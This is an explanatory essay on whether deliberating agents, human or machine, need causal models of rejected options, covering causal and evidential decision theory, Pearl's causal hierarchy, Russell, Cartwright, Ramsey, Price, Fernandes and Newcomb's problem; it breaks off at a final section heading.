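# Causal models of options that are never taken: what deliberation and learned agents need

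## Comparing options when only one will be taken

Deliberation is the weighing of possible acts by an agent who will perform one of them. Philosophers and economists in decision theory try to state rules for doing it well. Machine learning researchers build systems with a similar task, such as a program that steers a robot and must pick one of several actions at every step. The agent sees the results only of the option it takes. The others stay unrealised, so nobody observes what they would have led to. People disagree about whether the agent nevertheless needs a causal model of those unrealised options. Such a model describes which things in the world determine which others, and can be used to compute the effects of changing any of them.

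Suppose a commuter can drive home at four or at five, and she puts the chance of a traffic jam at 20 per cent if she leaves at four and 70 per cent if she leaves at five. A clear road is worth 10 points to her, a jam is worth nothing, and the extra hour at her desk is worth 3. Leaving at four scores 0.8 × 10 = 8 and leaving at five scores 0.3 × 10 + 3 = 6, so she leaves at four. She never takes the later drive, but she needed its score to make the choice, because she would have stayed until five if it had been 9.

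### Three weights for an outcome

The commuter's sum has a general form:

Score(A) = Σ_O w(O, A) × U(O)

Here A is an option, O is a possible outcome, U(O) is its utility (a number for how much the agent wants it), and w(O, A) is the weight that O receives when the agent considers A. The weight has to vary with the option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a student who reasons that studying for an exam is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. He mistakenly gives passing the same probability under both options, when studying raises it.

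Decision theorists disagree about how the weight should vary. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) treats the main theories of rational choice as different interpretations of this one term. Three interpretations matter most.

One way to weight an option's possible outcomes is by the probability of a counterfactual, P(A □→ O), which is how likely the agent thinks it is that O would result if A were done. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who may pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill but not both. If she were to take the $1, she would end up poorer, so that outcome gets the weight. According to Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, this is the earliest and simplest form of causal decision theory, and it assumes that each option has a definite outcome that would follow. Gallow's example of what happens when this assumption fails is a bet that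 costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If there is no fact about how the coin would land, then "you would lose $99" and "you would lose $100" are both false. Each gets probability zero, so the bet scores zero, the same as declining it, even though it is sure to lose money.

Another reading is the conditional probability P(O given A), defined as P(O and A) divided by P(A). It measures how probable O is once we learn that A happens. If we learned that the woman took the $1 bill, we would guess that she had a reason, such as Yudkowsky and Soares's suggestion of a strange man nearby who buys $1 bills for $1,000. The conditional probability that she ends up rich may therefore be substantial.

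The last is the interventional probability P(O given do(A)), where do(A) means that something sets A from outside, so that A's usual causes no longer determine it. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, describes it as the probability of O on condition that someone *makes* A happen. A randomised drug trial comes close to this, because a coin flip decides who takes the drug, instead of usual influences such as education and health insurance.

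All three weights would probably be the same for the drive home. They differ when an act is correlated with an outcome it does not cause, as in Newcomb's problem, where someone has already put money in a box or left it empty based on a forecast of the agent's choice.

### Before the choice and after it

At three o'clock the commuter can think "if I leave at four, I will miss the traffic". At six, having stayed, she can think "if I had left at four, I would have missed the traffic". Neither sentence would make sense at the other time. *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation* (Bonanno, 2020) uses a similar pair to distinguish the indicative conditional, which treats the matter as open, from the counterfactual, whose if-clause is false.

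"If I were to leave at four" is harder to classify. Bonanno thinks it hints that the speaker is already leaning against leaving. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, call such sentences counterfactuals, and decision theorists still use the word this broadly. A counterfactual in this sense states what would happen if something were the case, usually something that is not. An agent can therefore use counterfactuals about an option that she goes on to take.

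Statisticians describe the same change in terms of potential outcomes. An option's potential outcome is the result that would follow if one took it. Wu and Wang (2026) write in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* that potential outcomes exist in theory before any measurement, and that afterwards one of them is factual and the rest are counterfactual. So during deliberation no option is contrary to fact yet, and each is still a hypothesis about what the agent will do. Bonanno explicitly assumes that, for every available act, the agent considers it possible that he will take it.

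The assumption matters a great deal for the weakest kind of conditional, the material conditional, which reads "if A then B" as "either not A, or B" and so counts as true whenever A is false. In Bonanno's example, Bob wants a hot shower in a foreign hotel. The left tap has no label and the right one has a "c", which he takes to mean "cold". If he turns the right tap, the material conditionals "if Bob turns the left tap, hot water flows" and "if Bob turns the left tap, cold water flows" are both true, regardless of the plumbing. After the choice, such conditionals are therefore useless for judging the rejected tap. They are informative before the choice because Bob still thinks he may turn either tap, and believing "if left, then hot" rules out the possibility that he turns the left tap and cold water flows.

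### A causal model with three variables

A causal model consists of variables and, for each variable that has causes in the model, a rule that gives its value, or the probabilities of its values, from those causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) works through a small one about a woman named Cheryl:

banana ← potassium deficiency → migraine

The arrows run from cause to effect. Cheryl has the deficiency on 20 per cent of days and cannot tell when she has it. On those days she eats a banana with probability .9 and gets a migraine with probability .9; on other days both probabilities are .1. A banana is worth 1 to her, and a migraine is worth −20.

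When outcomes are weighted by conditional probabilities, eating a banana looks much worse than abstaining. She has the deficiency on most of the days she eats one, so the probability of a migraine is about .65 given a banana and .12 given none. The scores are about −12 for eating and −2.4 for abstaining.

To compute the effect of an intervention, we replace the variable's rule with the chosen value and leave the other rules unchanged. In the diagram, this removes the arrow into "banana". The deficiency keeps its probability of .2 whatever Cheryl eats, so the probability of a migraine is .2 × .9 + .8 × .1 = .26 either way. Eating scores −4.2 and abstaining −5.2, so she should have the banana. (Defenders of conditional probability have replies, which depend on what Cheryl knows about her own choosing.) The counterfactual weight leads to the same choice here, because before she acts, the probability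 that a migraine would follow a banana equals the interventional probability.

After the event the two can differ. Suppose Cheryl ate the banana, has a migraine by noon, and wonders whether she would have escaped it by skipping breakfast. To answer her question, we update the model's background conditions on what actually happened, replace the rule for "banana" with "none", and recompute. What happened includes the migraine, and nothing that produced it depends on the banana, so she would certainly have had it anyway. The .26 was the right figure at breakfast time, but at noon she is asking about today, and the .26 applies to days like this one in general.

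The gap is harder to close when the effect is real. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, Ted has breathed in asbestos and developed lung cancer. Among people like him, 11 per cent of those exposed develop it and 6 per cent of those not exposed, and we assume that no hidden common cause distorts the comparison. Would Ted have stayed healthy without the asbestos? Exposed people who fall ill are either "doomed", meaning they would fall ill regardless, or "sensitive", meaning they fall ill only if exposed. Since the doomed would also fall ill unexposed, they make up at most 6 per cent of the population, and they might make up none of it. The sensitive therefore make up between 5 and 11 per cent, and the probability that asbestos made the difference for Ted is between 5/11, about .45, and 1. A court cannot determine from the two percentages, even if it knows them exactly, whether asbestos more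 probably than not made the difference. Those percentages are enough, though, for someone deciding whether to take a job with asbestos.

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, arranges such questions in three levels: association (what does a symptom indicate about a disease?), intervention (will aspirin cure my headache?) and counterfactuals (was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?). Answering a question takes information from its own level or a higher one. Even a perfect experiment can't settle whether aspirin stopped a particular headache, because nobody can rerun that headache without the pill. Collecting more observations usually doesn't make up for the lack of an experiment either. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a proof by Bareinboim and colleagues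 that for almost all causal models, observational data leave both interventional and counterfactual quantities undetermined.

The border between the intervention and counterfactual levels is partly a matter of convention. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) counts as counterfactual any question about how people who received one treatment would have fared under another. Wu and Wang place the average version of that question at the level of intervention, because it doesn't concern how the two outcomes are related in the same person. They add that knowing this relationship need not improve a decision.

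On either convention, choosing by the interventional weight requires information from the middle level, and judging what a rejected option would have done on that very occasion generally requires more. The middle level can be enough even for an unorthodox theory. Yudkowsky and Soares propose that an agent should choose the output of her decision procedure instead of a physical act, and *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) finds that such an agent also needs a model of interventions, but one that includes her decision rule as a variable.

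### What "requires" can mean, and what an agent might hold

The claim that choosing requires a causal model can mean three things. The first is that a process does not count as deliberation unless it represents something about where the rejected acts lead. The game theorist Robert Aumann, whom Bonanno quotes, is close to this view when he argues that making a decision *means* choosing among alternatives, and hence considering what would happen if one did something else. The second is that an agent without causal information chooses badly, even if she can perhaps still deliberate. Gibbard and Harper take a similar line when they call it rational to ask, of each act, what would happen if one performed it. Vassend says that evidential and causal decision theorists, who favour conditional and causal weights respectively, disagree about how far *rational* decisions need causal information. The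 third claim is about competence, and Pearl applied it to machines in 2018 when he argued that learning systems would not reach human-level performance without causal models.

Bob's shower shows that someone can deliberate and act rationally but still get a bad result. Bob compares both taps, so he deliberates. He turns the left one, which he believes will run hot, so he acts rationally by Bonanno's definition, but he gets cold water. A regular guest who turns the right-hand tap out of habit gets a hot shower without comparing the taps.

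It also matters how much the agent is supposed to hold. Cheryl might hold any of the following, in descending order of causal content.

| What the agent holds | In Cheryl's case | What she cannot work out from it alone |
|---|---|---|
| A full causal model | The diagram, with its probabilities | Nothing that bears on this choice, once she adds her utilities |
| A map from options to outcome probabilities | Migraine .26 with a banana, .26 without | The effect of an option not on the list, such as treating the deficiency |
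| Conditional probabilities | Migraine .65 given a banana, .12 given none | How much of the difference the banana causes |
| A bare stored score for each option | Banana −4.2, no banana −5.2 | New scores, if she comes to mind migraines less |

The full model yields everything below it, though the scores again require utilities as well. Cheryl can also compute from the diagram that curing the deficiency would lower the chance of a migraine to .1, though she has never tried it. The map, which is the higher of the middle two rows, does not yield the row below it, because .65 and .12 cannot be recovered from a pair of .26s. It ranks higher because its numbers describe what acts bring about.

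Yudkowsky and Soares allow an agent to represent an option with as little as a table of outcome probabilities or a rough summary of one, which they compare to notes on scratch paper. A stored score contains even less information because it leaves out the outcomes, but an agent with a score for each option can still choose by picking the highest. Many learning systems use such scores, which researchers call action values. A score's usefulness still depends on how the agent obtained it. If Cheryl averaged her results over a thousand ordinary breakfasts with a banana, she would store about −12, but she would store about −4.2 if she had let a coin flip decide each time whether she ate one.

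## Russell's causal series and the place of desire in it

Cheryl's scores combine how much she wants each outcome with what she thinks each breakfast would cause. The philosopher Bertrand Russell explained purposeful action with the same two factors, but he mentioned only the act the agent performs.

Russell reached his account of the causal series while attacking the notion of causation. In "On the Notion of Cause", a 1912 lecture reprinted in *Mysticism and Logic and Other Essays* (Russell, 1917), he argued that advanced sciences have no use for the philosophers' principle "same cause, same effect", because physicists work with equations instead. In *Our Knowledge of the External World*, Russell (1914) kept a "rough and loose" sense of "cause" for everyday regularities that may have exceptions, and used it to describe human action.

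### Desire, act and result

Russell's example is the sentence "Brutus killed Caesar". To kill someone, he suggests, is to cause that person's death intentionally. Three events are involved:

- A: Brutus wants Caesar dead and believes that stabbing him will cause his death.
- B: Brutus stabs Caesar.
- C: Caesar dies.

A causes B, and B causes C. Russell puts both a desire and a belief into A because it takes both to produce the stabbing. If the belief is true, the series ends in the event Brutus wanted; otherwise he is disappointed. The belief is itself about causation, so even in this bare description Brutus has a causal model of a sort, with a single arrow from stabbing to death.

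Russell then remarks that a scientist could equally well take the series in reverse, as people do at a coroner's inquest when they start from the body and work back to the motive. His reason is the form of physical laws. An astronomer who knows the positions of the planets at two moments can use the law of gravitation to calculate their positions at any other moment, earlier or later. One state "determines" another only in the mathematical sense that the second is a function of the first, and often the first is also a function of the second. So if Brutus had had different desires, he would not have brought about Caesar's death, and Russell thinks it is equally true that if Caesar had lived, Brutus would have had different desires.

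Both halves of that claim hold only if the surrounding circumstances stay the same. If Caesar had worn armour, he might have survived even though Brutus wanted him dead. Brutus's fellow conspirators could also have killed Caesar without him. Russell admits that acts often fail to achieve their purpose. The symmetry he has in mind holds between complete states of affairs, and a desire is only a small part of one.

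Russell explains why it seems natural to start with the desire partly by what people can easily observe. Bodily movements regularly follow decisions, apart from cases such as sudden paralysis, and results follow movements, with more exceptions. The causes of desires are harder to make out, so people come to think that desires arise from nothing and that causal series begin with them, a view he says no serious psychologist would accept. He adds that Brutus generally has to know his own desires before he can foresee their consequences, so inferring his desires from their consequences is no use to him, though the same kind of inference is vital when he wants to understand other people.

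### Different wishes, different past

Russell gives a more surprising version of the symmetry in the 1912 lecture. He imagines an opponent who objects that our wishes can change the future but not the past. Russell calls this a tautology, because people define an effect as something later than its cause. He adds that it does not follow that the past would have been the same if our present wishes had been different. Our wishes depend on the past, so "if our present wishes were different, the past would be different".

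In this kind of reasoning, which philosophers now call backtracking, we suppose a change in the present and infer a change in its past causes. An intervention changes the present without changing the past. In Cheryl's case, the probability that she has a potassium deficiency is about .03 if we learn that she skipped her banana and .69 if we learn that she ate one. Intervening on her breakfast does not change the probability that she has a deficiency.

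Backtracking is a poor guide to choice. Suppose Brutus wants Caesar dead because Caesar threatens the republic. If Brutus had not wanted him dead, Caesar would probably have been no threat, so not wanting to kill Caesar can seem to go with a safe republic. That gives Brutus no reason to spare him. Russell never recommends deciding this way, and his point is only about what depends on what. But his symmetrical laws don't specify which parts of the past a deliberator should hold fixed while she considers an option.

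In *Where Would We Be Without Counterfactuals?*, a lecture for the centenary of Russell's paper, Price thinks that Russell lost sight of the objection. However Russell defines "effect", we can still ask why it never makes sense to act for the sake of something earlier. For example, if someone has a ticket for yesterday's lottery and hasn't heard the result, why is it useless for her to try to make it the winning ticket today? Defining effects as the things we act for doesn't help, because we would then have two definitions of "effect" and would need to explain why they pick out the same events.

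Russell's own explanation has two parts. First, wishing depends on ignorance, and we are less ignorant of the past because we remember it. Second, a wish about the future often forms a "practically independent system" with its fulfilment. This second part relies on his idea of isolation. A system is *relatively isolated* for a period if, within some margin of error, it will behave the same way whatever the rest of the universe is like. It is *practically isolated* if some conditions elsewhere would disturb it by more than that margin, but there is reason to believe they do not occur. For example, the earth is relatively isolated with respect to falling bodies but not with respect to tides.

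Russell regards "A causes B" as the simplest case of a practically isolated system, and thinks it is a matter of luck whether it holds. If someone puts a penny in a ticket machine, an earthquake may disrupt the machine before the ticket comes out, so she can count on the ticket only if no such event occurs.

Isolation protects a forecast against changes outside the system, but comparing options means considering a change inside it. Suppose the ticket machine is faulty and delivers a ticket every minute whether anyone pays or not. With nothing outside disturbing it, a ticket reliably follows each penny. Someone deciding whether to pay still needs to know what happens if she keeps her penny, and she can't infer that from the machine's isolation.

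### If the series contains only the chosen act

Taken literally, Russell's A contains one belief, which is about the stabbing. Brutus may have thought of poison, or of leaving Caesar alone, but the series leaves out what he expected from either. On this reading, a purposeful act requires a single causal belief and no model of any rejected option. Many acts seem to fit this description. A thirsty person who sees a glass of water drinks it without thinking about what would happen if she didn't.

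The series does not explain why the agent did this and not something else. The commuter who could drive home at four or at five wants an extra hour at her desk and believes that staying until five would give her one. She has the same kind of desire and matching belief that moved Brutus, yet she leaves at four. To explain this, we have to mention the traffic at both times. Similarly, if Brutus thinks that poison would work as well as a dagger, he has one desire and two suitable beliefs, and nothing in the series determines which one he acts on. He might also be sure that Cassius will kill Caesar if he does not. He could still believe, correctly, that his own stab would cause the death, even though Caesar would die either way.

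One could reply that Brutus compared his options earlier, and that the desire at the start of the series is the result. This fits Russell's view that desires have causes of their own. But it puts the comparison before the series begins, and Russell says only that the causes at that stage are obscure.

### If general laws cover the rejected acts

Russell discusses a rejected option elsewhere in the same lecture, in a reply to the French philosopher Henri Bergson. Bergson held that a mental event can never recur exactly, because memory changes the person who has it. When we read a poem many times, each reading alters the next, and Bergson concluded that nobody can predict mental events from the past. Russell answers that all the previous readings together cause our present feeling, which varies with their number in a way we can easily grasp. "We decide at last not to read the poem again", he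 writes, because we know that this time it would bore us. A rough forecast of the boredom is enough to guide the decision.

The reader's forecast is about an act that never takes place, because the forecast leads her to reject it. She knows what to expect from a general law. Russell stresses that such a law relates kinds of cause to kinds of effect, and so applies to cases nobody has observed. Someone who knows how the time a body takes to fall depends on height can work out the time for a height from which nothing has yet fallen. Similarly, a reader who knows how her pleasure declines with each rereading can estimate, after ten readings, how much she would enjoy an eleventh.

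This gives Brutus more to deliberate with than the series did, at least if he knows laws that give an outcome for every value of some quantity. Such a law covers doing more, doing less and doing nothing, unlike "People die when stabbed", which covers only the stabbing.

Russell's example of the poem leaves part of the comparison unexplained. He mentions the boredom of reading but not what the reader expects if she does something else, and boredom is a reason to put the poem down only if the alternative is better. To rank her options, she needs a forecast for each one and a desire that applies to all the forecasts.

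It is also hard to see how the law applies to the eleventh reading, which never happens. Russell supports causal laws by induction, which extends what we have observed to cases we have not observed, such as the far side of the moon when he wrote. The eleventh reading is neither kind of case. As a material conditional, "if she reads it, she will be bored" is trivially true once she declines, like Bob's conditionals about the tap he left alone. Russell evidently means something stronger, but a law that only summarises actual events, whether past, present or future, does not support that stronger claim.

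A last gap is that Russell's laws allow inference in either direction, so they do not separate what an act does from what it indicates about the person who chooses it. The reader needs that distinction when deciding whether to read a poem for the eleventh time. People who do so are mostly those who still love the poem, so the overall record might show that eleventh readings are usually a pleasure and that picking up the book again is good evidence that someone will enjoy it. Yet another reading would bore this reader.

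Russell later wrote more favourably about causation. His 1948 book *Human Knowledge* introduces the "causal line", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Processes* describes as a forerunner of modern theories of causal processes. A causal line is a series of events in which we can infer something about some events from others without knowing anything about the surroundings. Examples include a person, a table or a photon persisting through time. When two events lie on one line, we may say that the earlier causes the later. Things generally persist and change gradually, which is another reason why isolated systems are common enough for everyday planning.

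Russell's causal line adds little to the comparison of options, because he still defines it by what we can infer. The philosopher Wesley Salmon objected that a spot of light sweeping along a wall would then qualify as a causal line, since we can predict its later positions from its earlier ones. But the spot at one place does not produce the spot at the next, and a person who holds a red filter against the wall colours the spot only where the filter is. Someone who wanted to change the spot further along would have to know that it depends on the lamp.

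### The life insurance letter

The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright used the difference between predicting an outcome and producing it to argue against Russell. Her paper *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (1979) begins with a letter from TIAA, a company that insured college teachers. The company told her that its policyholders live longer on average than the customers of commercial insurers, but that it would not be true to say she would live longer if she owned a policy. Cartwright takes it to be an objective fact that buying the policy is an ineffective strategy for prolonging one's life, whatever anyone wants or believes.

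She distinguishes laws of association, which state how often two things occur together, from causal laws, such as "smoking causes lung cancer". She agrees with Russell that causal laws can't be derived from laws of association. But he also held that there are no other laws than those of association, and she thinks the letter shows he was wrong. The association between owning a policy and living long is real, so laws of association alone can't explain why buying a policy is a bad strategy for living longer.

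Cartwright's example of smoking and exercise is a counterexample to the natural proposal that a strategy S is effective for a goal G if G is more probable given S. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose half the population smokes, and 80 per cent of smokers exercise but only 20 per cent of non-smokers do. Among people who exercise, 10 per cent of smokers and 5 per cent of non-smokers get heart disease. Among people who don't, 40 per cent of smokers and 30 per cent of non-smokers get it. Smoking is harmful in both groups. Yet only 16 per cent of all smokers get heart disease, compared with 25 per cent of all non-smokers, because most smokers exercise, which lowers their risk.

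Cartwright's remedy is to divide the population by the other causes of the goal and to weight each group by its overall share. Writing K for a combination of those causes, S is an effective strategy for G when

Σ_K P(G given S and K) × P(K) > Σ_K P(G given K) × P(K)

Suppose the goal is to avoid heart disease. Half the population exercises, so the left side for smoking is 0.5 × .90 + 0.5 × .60 = .75. The right side is the proportion of the whole population that avoids heart disease, .795. Smoking therefore lowers the chance of success. The left side is calculated the same way as Cheryl's .26 chance of a migraine, with exercise in place of the potassium deficiency.

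We have to divide the population by the right factors. If we leave out exercise, smoking looks healthy, and if we include factors that are not causes, we can also go wrong. Cartwright cites the graduate school at Berkeley, which rejected women more often than men. When Bickel and colleagues compared applicants within each department, the gap disappeared in most of the 85 departments, because women tended to apply where rejection rates were high. Many people accepted this as a defence against the charge of discrimination. Nobody would have accepted it if the gap had disappeared when applicants were divided by roller skating skill, because we know that applying to a crowded department causes rejection and we don't believe that roller skating does. Cartwright concludes that we can choose the right division only by using causal laws.

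Her formula separates knowledge of counterfactuals from knowledge of causes, which people often conflate when they ask what a deliberator needs to know about a rejected option. She chose it because it contains no counterfactuals. In 1979 there was no accepted way to measure the probability of a counterfactual, whereas anyone can estimate the probabilities in her formula from events that occur. But the deliberator still has to know what else causes the goal. The reader of the poem, for instance, would have to compare herself only with people whose liking for it has faded as much as hers.

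Thirty years later, Cartwright (2009) returned to the letter in *How To Do Things With Causes*. She still holds that associations alone cannot distinguish good strategies from bad, but she calls her earlier argument "no good" because it assumed that a formula for detecting a cause can also be used to predict what will happen when we introduce that cause. This is often false because introducing the cause changes other things. When California halved the size of school classes, it quickly needed twice as many teachers and classrooms and could not find enough good ones. Reading scores did not improve as planned, so the policy was not an effective strategy, even if small classes help children to read.

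Cartwright now argues that most causal laws hold only within a stable arrangement of parts, which she calls a nomological machine. Pressing a certain lever makes a car accelerate, but pressing most levers does not. Winding up a toy soldier makes him march, unless one winds too tightly and breaks the spring. Russell had made a similar point about isolated systems, but he had in mind outside disturbances such as an earthquake, whereas in the toy soldier example the act itself does the damage. This is a particular problem for options nobody has tried, since an agent may know the causal law from milder cases but not know whether the new act would leave the arrangement intact.

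### Starting from the deliberator

For Cartwright, causal laws come first and explain why some strategies work. Frank Ramsey, a younger Cambridge colleague of Russell's, had already suggested the reverse order. In *General Propositions and Causality*, a 1929 manuscript, he tries to explain the difference between cause and effect by looking at the situation of someone deliberating. *Epilogue*, an essay on Ramsey's pragmatism, notes that he called the result a psychological analysis of causal judgement, not a metaphysics of causation.

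Ramsey observes that a person's action can be a sign of the past for somebody else, or for the same person later. But while she is choosing, she treats what she might do now as irrelevant to the probability of anything that has already happened, and relevant only to what comes afterwards. "My present action", he writes, "is an ultimate and the only ultimate contingency." When the agent deliberates, she traces the consequences of each possible action, starting from her choice. Ramsey thinks that our general distinction between cause and effect comes from this practice.

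Price develops the idea into an answer to Cartwright. Suppose a professor is deciding whether to buy a TIAA policy. An actuary who learns that she has bought one can infer that she is probably a college teacher and so probably healthy. The professor cannot draw that inference from a purchase she is still deciding on. She sees the purchase as up to her and unrelated to the health she already has, so from her position the link between the policy and long life disappears. The link between giving up smoking and long life remains. According to Price, causal connections are the ones that remain when we take the agent's position, so we need no further layer of causal laws to explain which strategies are effective.

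Ramsey's account allows for rejected options from the outset, whereas Russell's series has only an act B and a result C. Ramsey's agent can produce "A or A′", each with its own consequences, and she treats both as independent of the past. Ramsey also had a theory of the conditionals she uses to do so. The agent doesn't need a causal model before she compares the options, because comparing them in this way amounts to treating them as causes.

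The weak point is the claim that the agent must treat her action as independent of everything she knows. Price defends it by pointing out that it sounds absurd to say "I know I'll vote for Obama, but I'm still making up my mind". He infers that a deliberating agent cannot take herself to have any evidence about what she will do. But his example involves certainty, and the absurdity fades when the evidence is weaker. A diner can think it 90 per cent likely that she will order her usual dish and still read the menu with an open mind. If so, Cheryl can perhaps also regard her choice of a banana as evidence about her potassium level.

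Ramsey also gives no reason why the events that an agent treats as independent of her choice should all lie in the past. Russell's explanation was memory, but Price finds it inadequate because we remember little of the past and know some of the future. Price credits a better explanation to the Oxford philosopher Michael Dummett, who argued that people could coherently take themselves to affect a past event, provided that they did not think they could find out about it before acting. His example was retrospective prayer, in which someone prays that an event already over has turned out well. The past event must also be reliably correlated with what the person does. The person with a ticket for yesterday's lottery may not know the result, but has nothing to try because nothing they do is correlated with it. On this view, the rule that we cannot affect the past is nearly always right, but it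 rests on the fact that we can usually learn about the past without waiting to see what we decide.

### Decisions as evidence

Price ties causation to the way things look to an agent, which makes some philosophers worry that it becomes a matter of perspective. Fernandes, in *A Deliberative Approach to Causation*, keeps the link with deliberation but rests it on objective evidence. In her account, A is a cause of B if and only if an agent's deciding on A for the sake of B, in "proper deliberation", would be good evidence of B. Deliberation is proper when three conditions hold:

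- The agent's deciding on an option is good evidence that the option will come about.
- Her evidence leaves open which of several incompatible options she will decide on.
- Her evidence leaves open whether the result she is aiming at obtains.

In Fernandes's example, Tamsin is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Her decision to take it is good evidence that she will stay dry, so on Fernandes's account taking it is a cause of staying dry. Tamsin also has a habit of taking her umbrella when she sees rain, which makes her decision good evidence of rain as well, but the account does not imply that taking the umbrella causes the rain. If Tamsin has seen the rain, her evidence already settles that it is raining, and she cannot properly deliberate about bringing it about. If she has not seen it, the habit is not triggered, and her decision is no longer evidence of rain for her or for anyone else,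 including her housemate Tod, who might otherwise use her behaviour as a weather forecast.

The same reasoning explains why causes come before their effects. Fernandes argues that when decisions are correlated with past events, the correlation normally runs through something in the agent's mind, such as a perception or a desire, which already gives her evidence of the past. No such state connects a decision to its later results. This depends on people deliberating before they decide and not after, which Fernandes explains by memory, because an agent who remembers her decision can no longer be uncertain about it. Fernandes explains memory in turn by the highly ordered state of the early universe, which allows the present to contain records of the past but not of the future. Price thought memory could not explain what Russell used it to explain, but in Fernandes's account it is one part of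 a longer explanation.

The second condition requires the agent to have more than one option open, but the test itself is only whether a single decision is good evidence of the result. When rain is possible but unlikely, Tamsin's decision to take the umbrella is good evidence that she will stay dry, and so is a decision to leave it at home. She has to compare the two to see whether the umbrella is worth carrying. Fernandes suggests such a comparison in a note on probabilistic causes, which counts A as relevant to B when a decision in favour of A makes B more or less likely than it would be without that decision. This version makes the rejected option part of the definition of causation.

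Critics have long objected that agency theories are circular. Daniel Hausman and James Woodward pointed out that if "A causes B" means that bringing about A is a way of bringing about B, the explanation uses a causal notion. Fernandes avoids this by describing deliberation in terms of evidence and uncertainty. She adds that even if evidence turned out to involve causation, we understand evidence well enough independently for the account to be informative.

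Fernandes has more difficulty with causes that no agent could ever choose, such as earthquakes, or events in the early universe before there were any agents. She asks us to imagine a non-physical agent whose decision would settle whether the event occurs. Sometimes the earlier state of the universe already settles this, which leaves the imaginary agent nothing to decide. We must then break the evidential connection between the event and what came before, and keep its connections with what comes later. She concedes that this may look artificial, but replies that our interest in such causes derives from our interest in the ones we can control. However, a causal modeller computes an intervention in the same way, by breaking the connection with earlier causes and keeping the later ones. An agent who had to evaluate such cases would need to know which connections to break, and that is much of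 the information a causal model would provide.

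## Counterfactual dependence in causal decision theory

An agent who knows which connections to break can work out what would happen if she took each of her options. Causal decision theory is a rule for choosing by such judgements. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker suggested it in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, and Gibbard and Harper developed it in a paper that first appeared in 1978. Since an agent is often unsure what would happen if she did A, they weight each outcome by the probability of the matching counterfactual:

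U(A) = Σ_O P(A □→ O) × D(O)

D(O), for "desirability", is how much she wants the outcome O. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Gibbard and Harper contrast this score, the act's utility, with its news value:

V(A) = Σ_O P(O given A) × D(O)

The news value V of an act A measures how welcome it would be for the agent to learn that she is going to do A. An act can have a high V merely because it is a sign of something good, but it gains in utility U only if it promotes something good. Gibbard and Harper hold that a rational agent maximises U.

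### Newcomb's problem

The two scores come apart in a problem that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already forecast her choice. He put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expected her to take it alone, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. Suppose that he is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice people make, and that she cares only about money. The news values are:

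V(one box) = .99 × 1,000,000 + .01 × 0 = 990,000

V(both boxes) = .99 × 1,000 + .01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

To calculate U, let q be her credence that the opaque box is full. Her act cannot change what is in the box, so "if I were to take one box, I would get $1,000,000" is true exactly when the box is full, and its probability is q. The utilities are therefore:

U(one box) = q × 1,000,000

U(both boxes) = q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

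Taking both boxes scores 1,000 more whatever q is.

Critics object that people who take one box end up much richer, averaging $990,000 to two-boxers' $11,000. Causal decision theorists accept these averages but reply that the problem rewards irrationality, and that even a one-boxer who wins the million would have had $1,000 more if she had taken both boxes. The averages mostly compare people who faced a full box with people who faced an empty one, whereas U compares two acts by one person facing the same box.

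Less fanciful choices have the same structure. Cheryl's choice about the banana is one, because it was a sign of her migraine but did not cause it. Another is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two isolated people does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. If the two think alike, one person's cooperation is good evidence that the other cooperates too, though neither can influence the other.

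### One hypothesis for every option

In 1981 Lewis proposed a version of the theory that puts the causal information into a set of hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis, K, is a full statement of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on her options. Exactly one such hypothesis is true, and she divides her credence among them:

U(A) = Σ_K P(K) × V(A and K)

In Newcomb's problem there are two hypotheses, and each one covers both options.

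| Dependency hypothesis | If she takes one box | If she takes both |
|---|---|---|
| The opaque box is full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| The opaque box is empty | $0 | $1,000 |

The agent's choice selects a column, and the row is already settled. She cannot believe that a row is true without believing something about the option she will reject. If she takes one box and finds the million, she learns which row is true, and so learns that both boxes would have brought her $1,001,000. A result does not always show which row is true. Ted, for instance, cannot tell from his lung cancer whether he was "doomed" or "sensitive".

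News value is the sum over K of P(K given A) × V(A and K). Lewis's formula replaces P(K given A) with P(K). The probability that the box is full is .99 given that she takes one box and .01 given that she takes both, but Lewis uses the same probability, q, for both options.

Lewis's score equals Gibbard and Harper's if each option has a definite outcome that includes everything the agent cares about. The probability of "if I were to do A, O would result" is then the total probability of the rows that contain that conditional. Gallow proves this and shows how Lewis's version works when the outcome is not definite, since a dependency hypothesis can state the chances that each option would produce. Gibbard and Harper's formula can score the $100 bet on a coin toss at zero. Lewis's version, with chances included, scores it at −99.5, because the bettor would have an equal chance of losing $99 and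 losing $100.

Sometimes even the chances seem indefinite. The philosopher James Joyce asks how likely it is that, if you had one more child than you ever will, she would become a dentist. He thinks there is no answer, because nothing in the actual world makes any particular figure reasonable.

Brian Skyrms, another founder of the theory, built his hypotheses from factors outside the agent's influence, such as the contents of the box. His formula has the same form as Cartwright's test for effective strategies. Skyrms distrusted ordinary counterfactuals because they are ambiguous, but he accepted a counterfactual version of his theory once he had defined the counterfactuals in terms of chance.

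### The agent's forecast of her own choice

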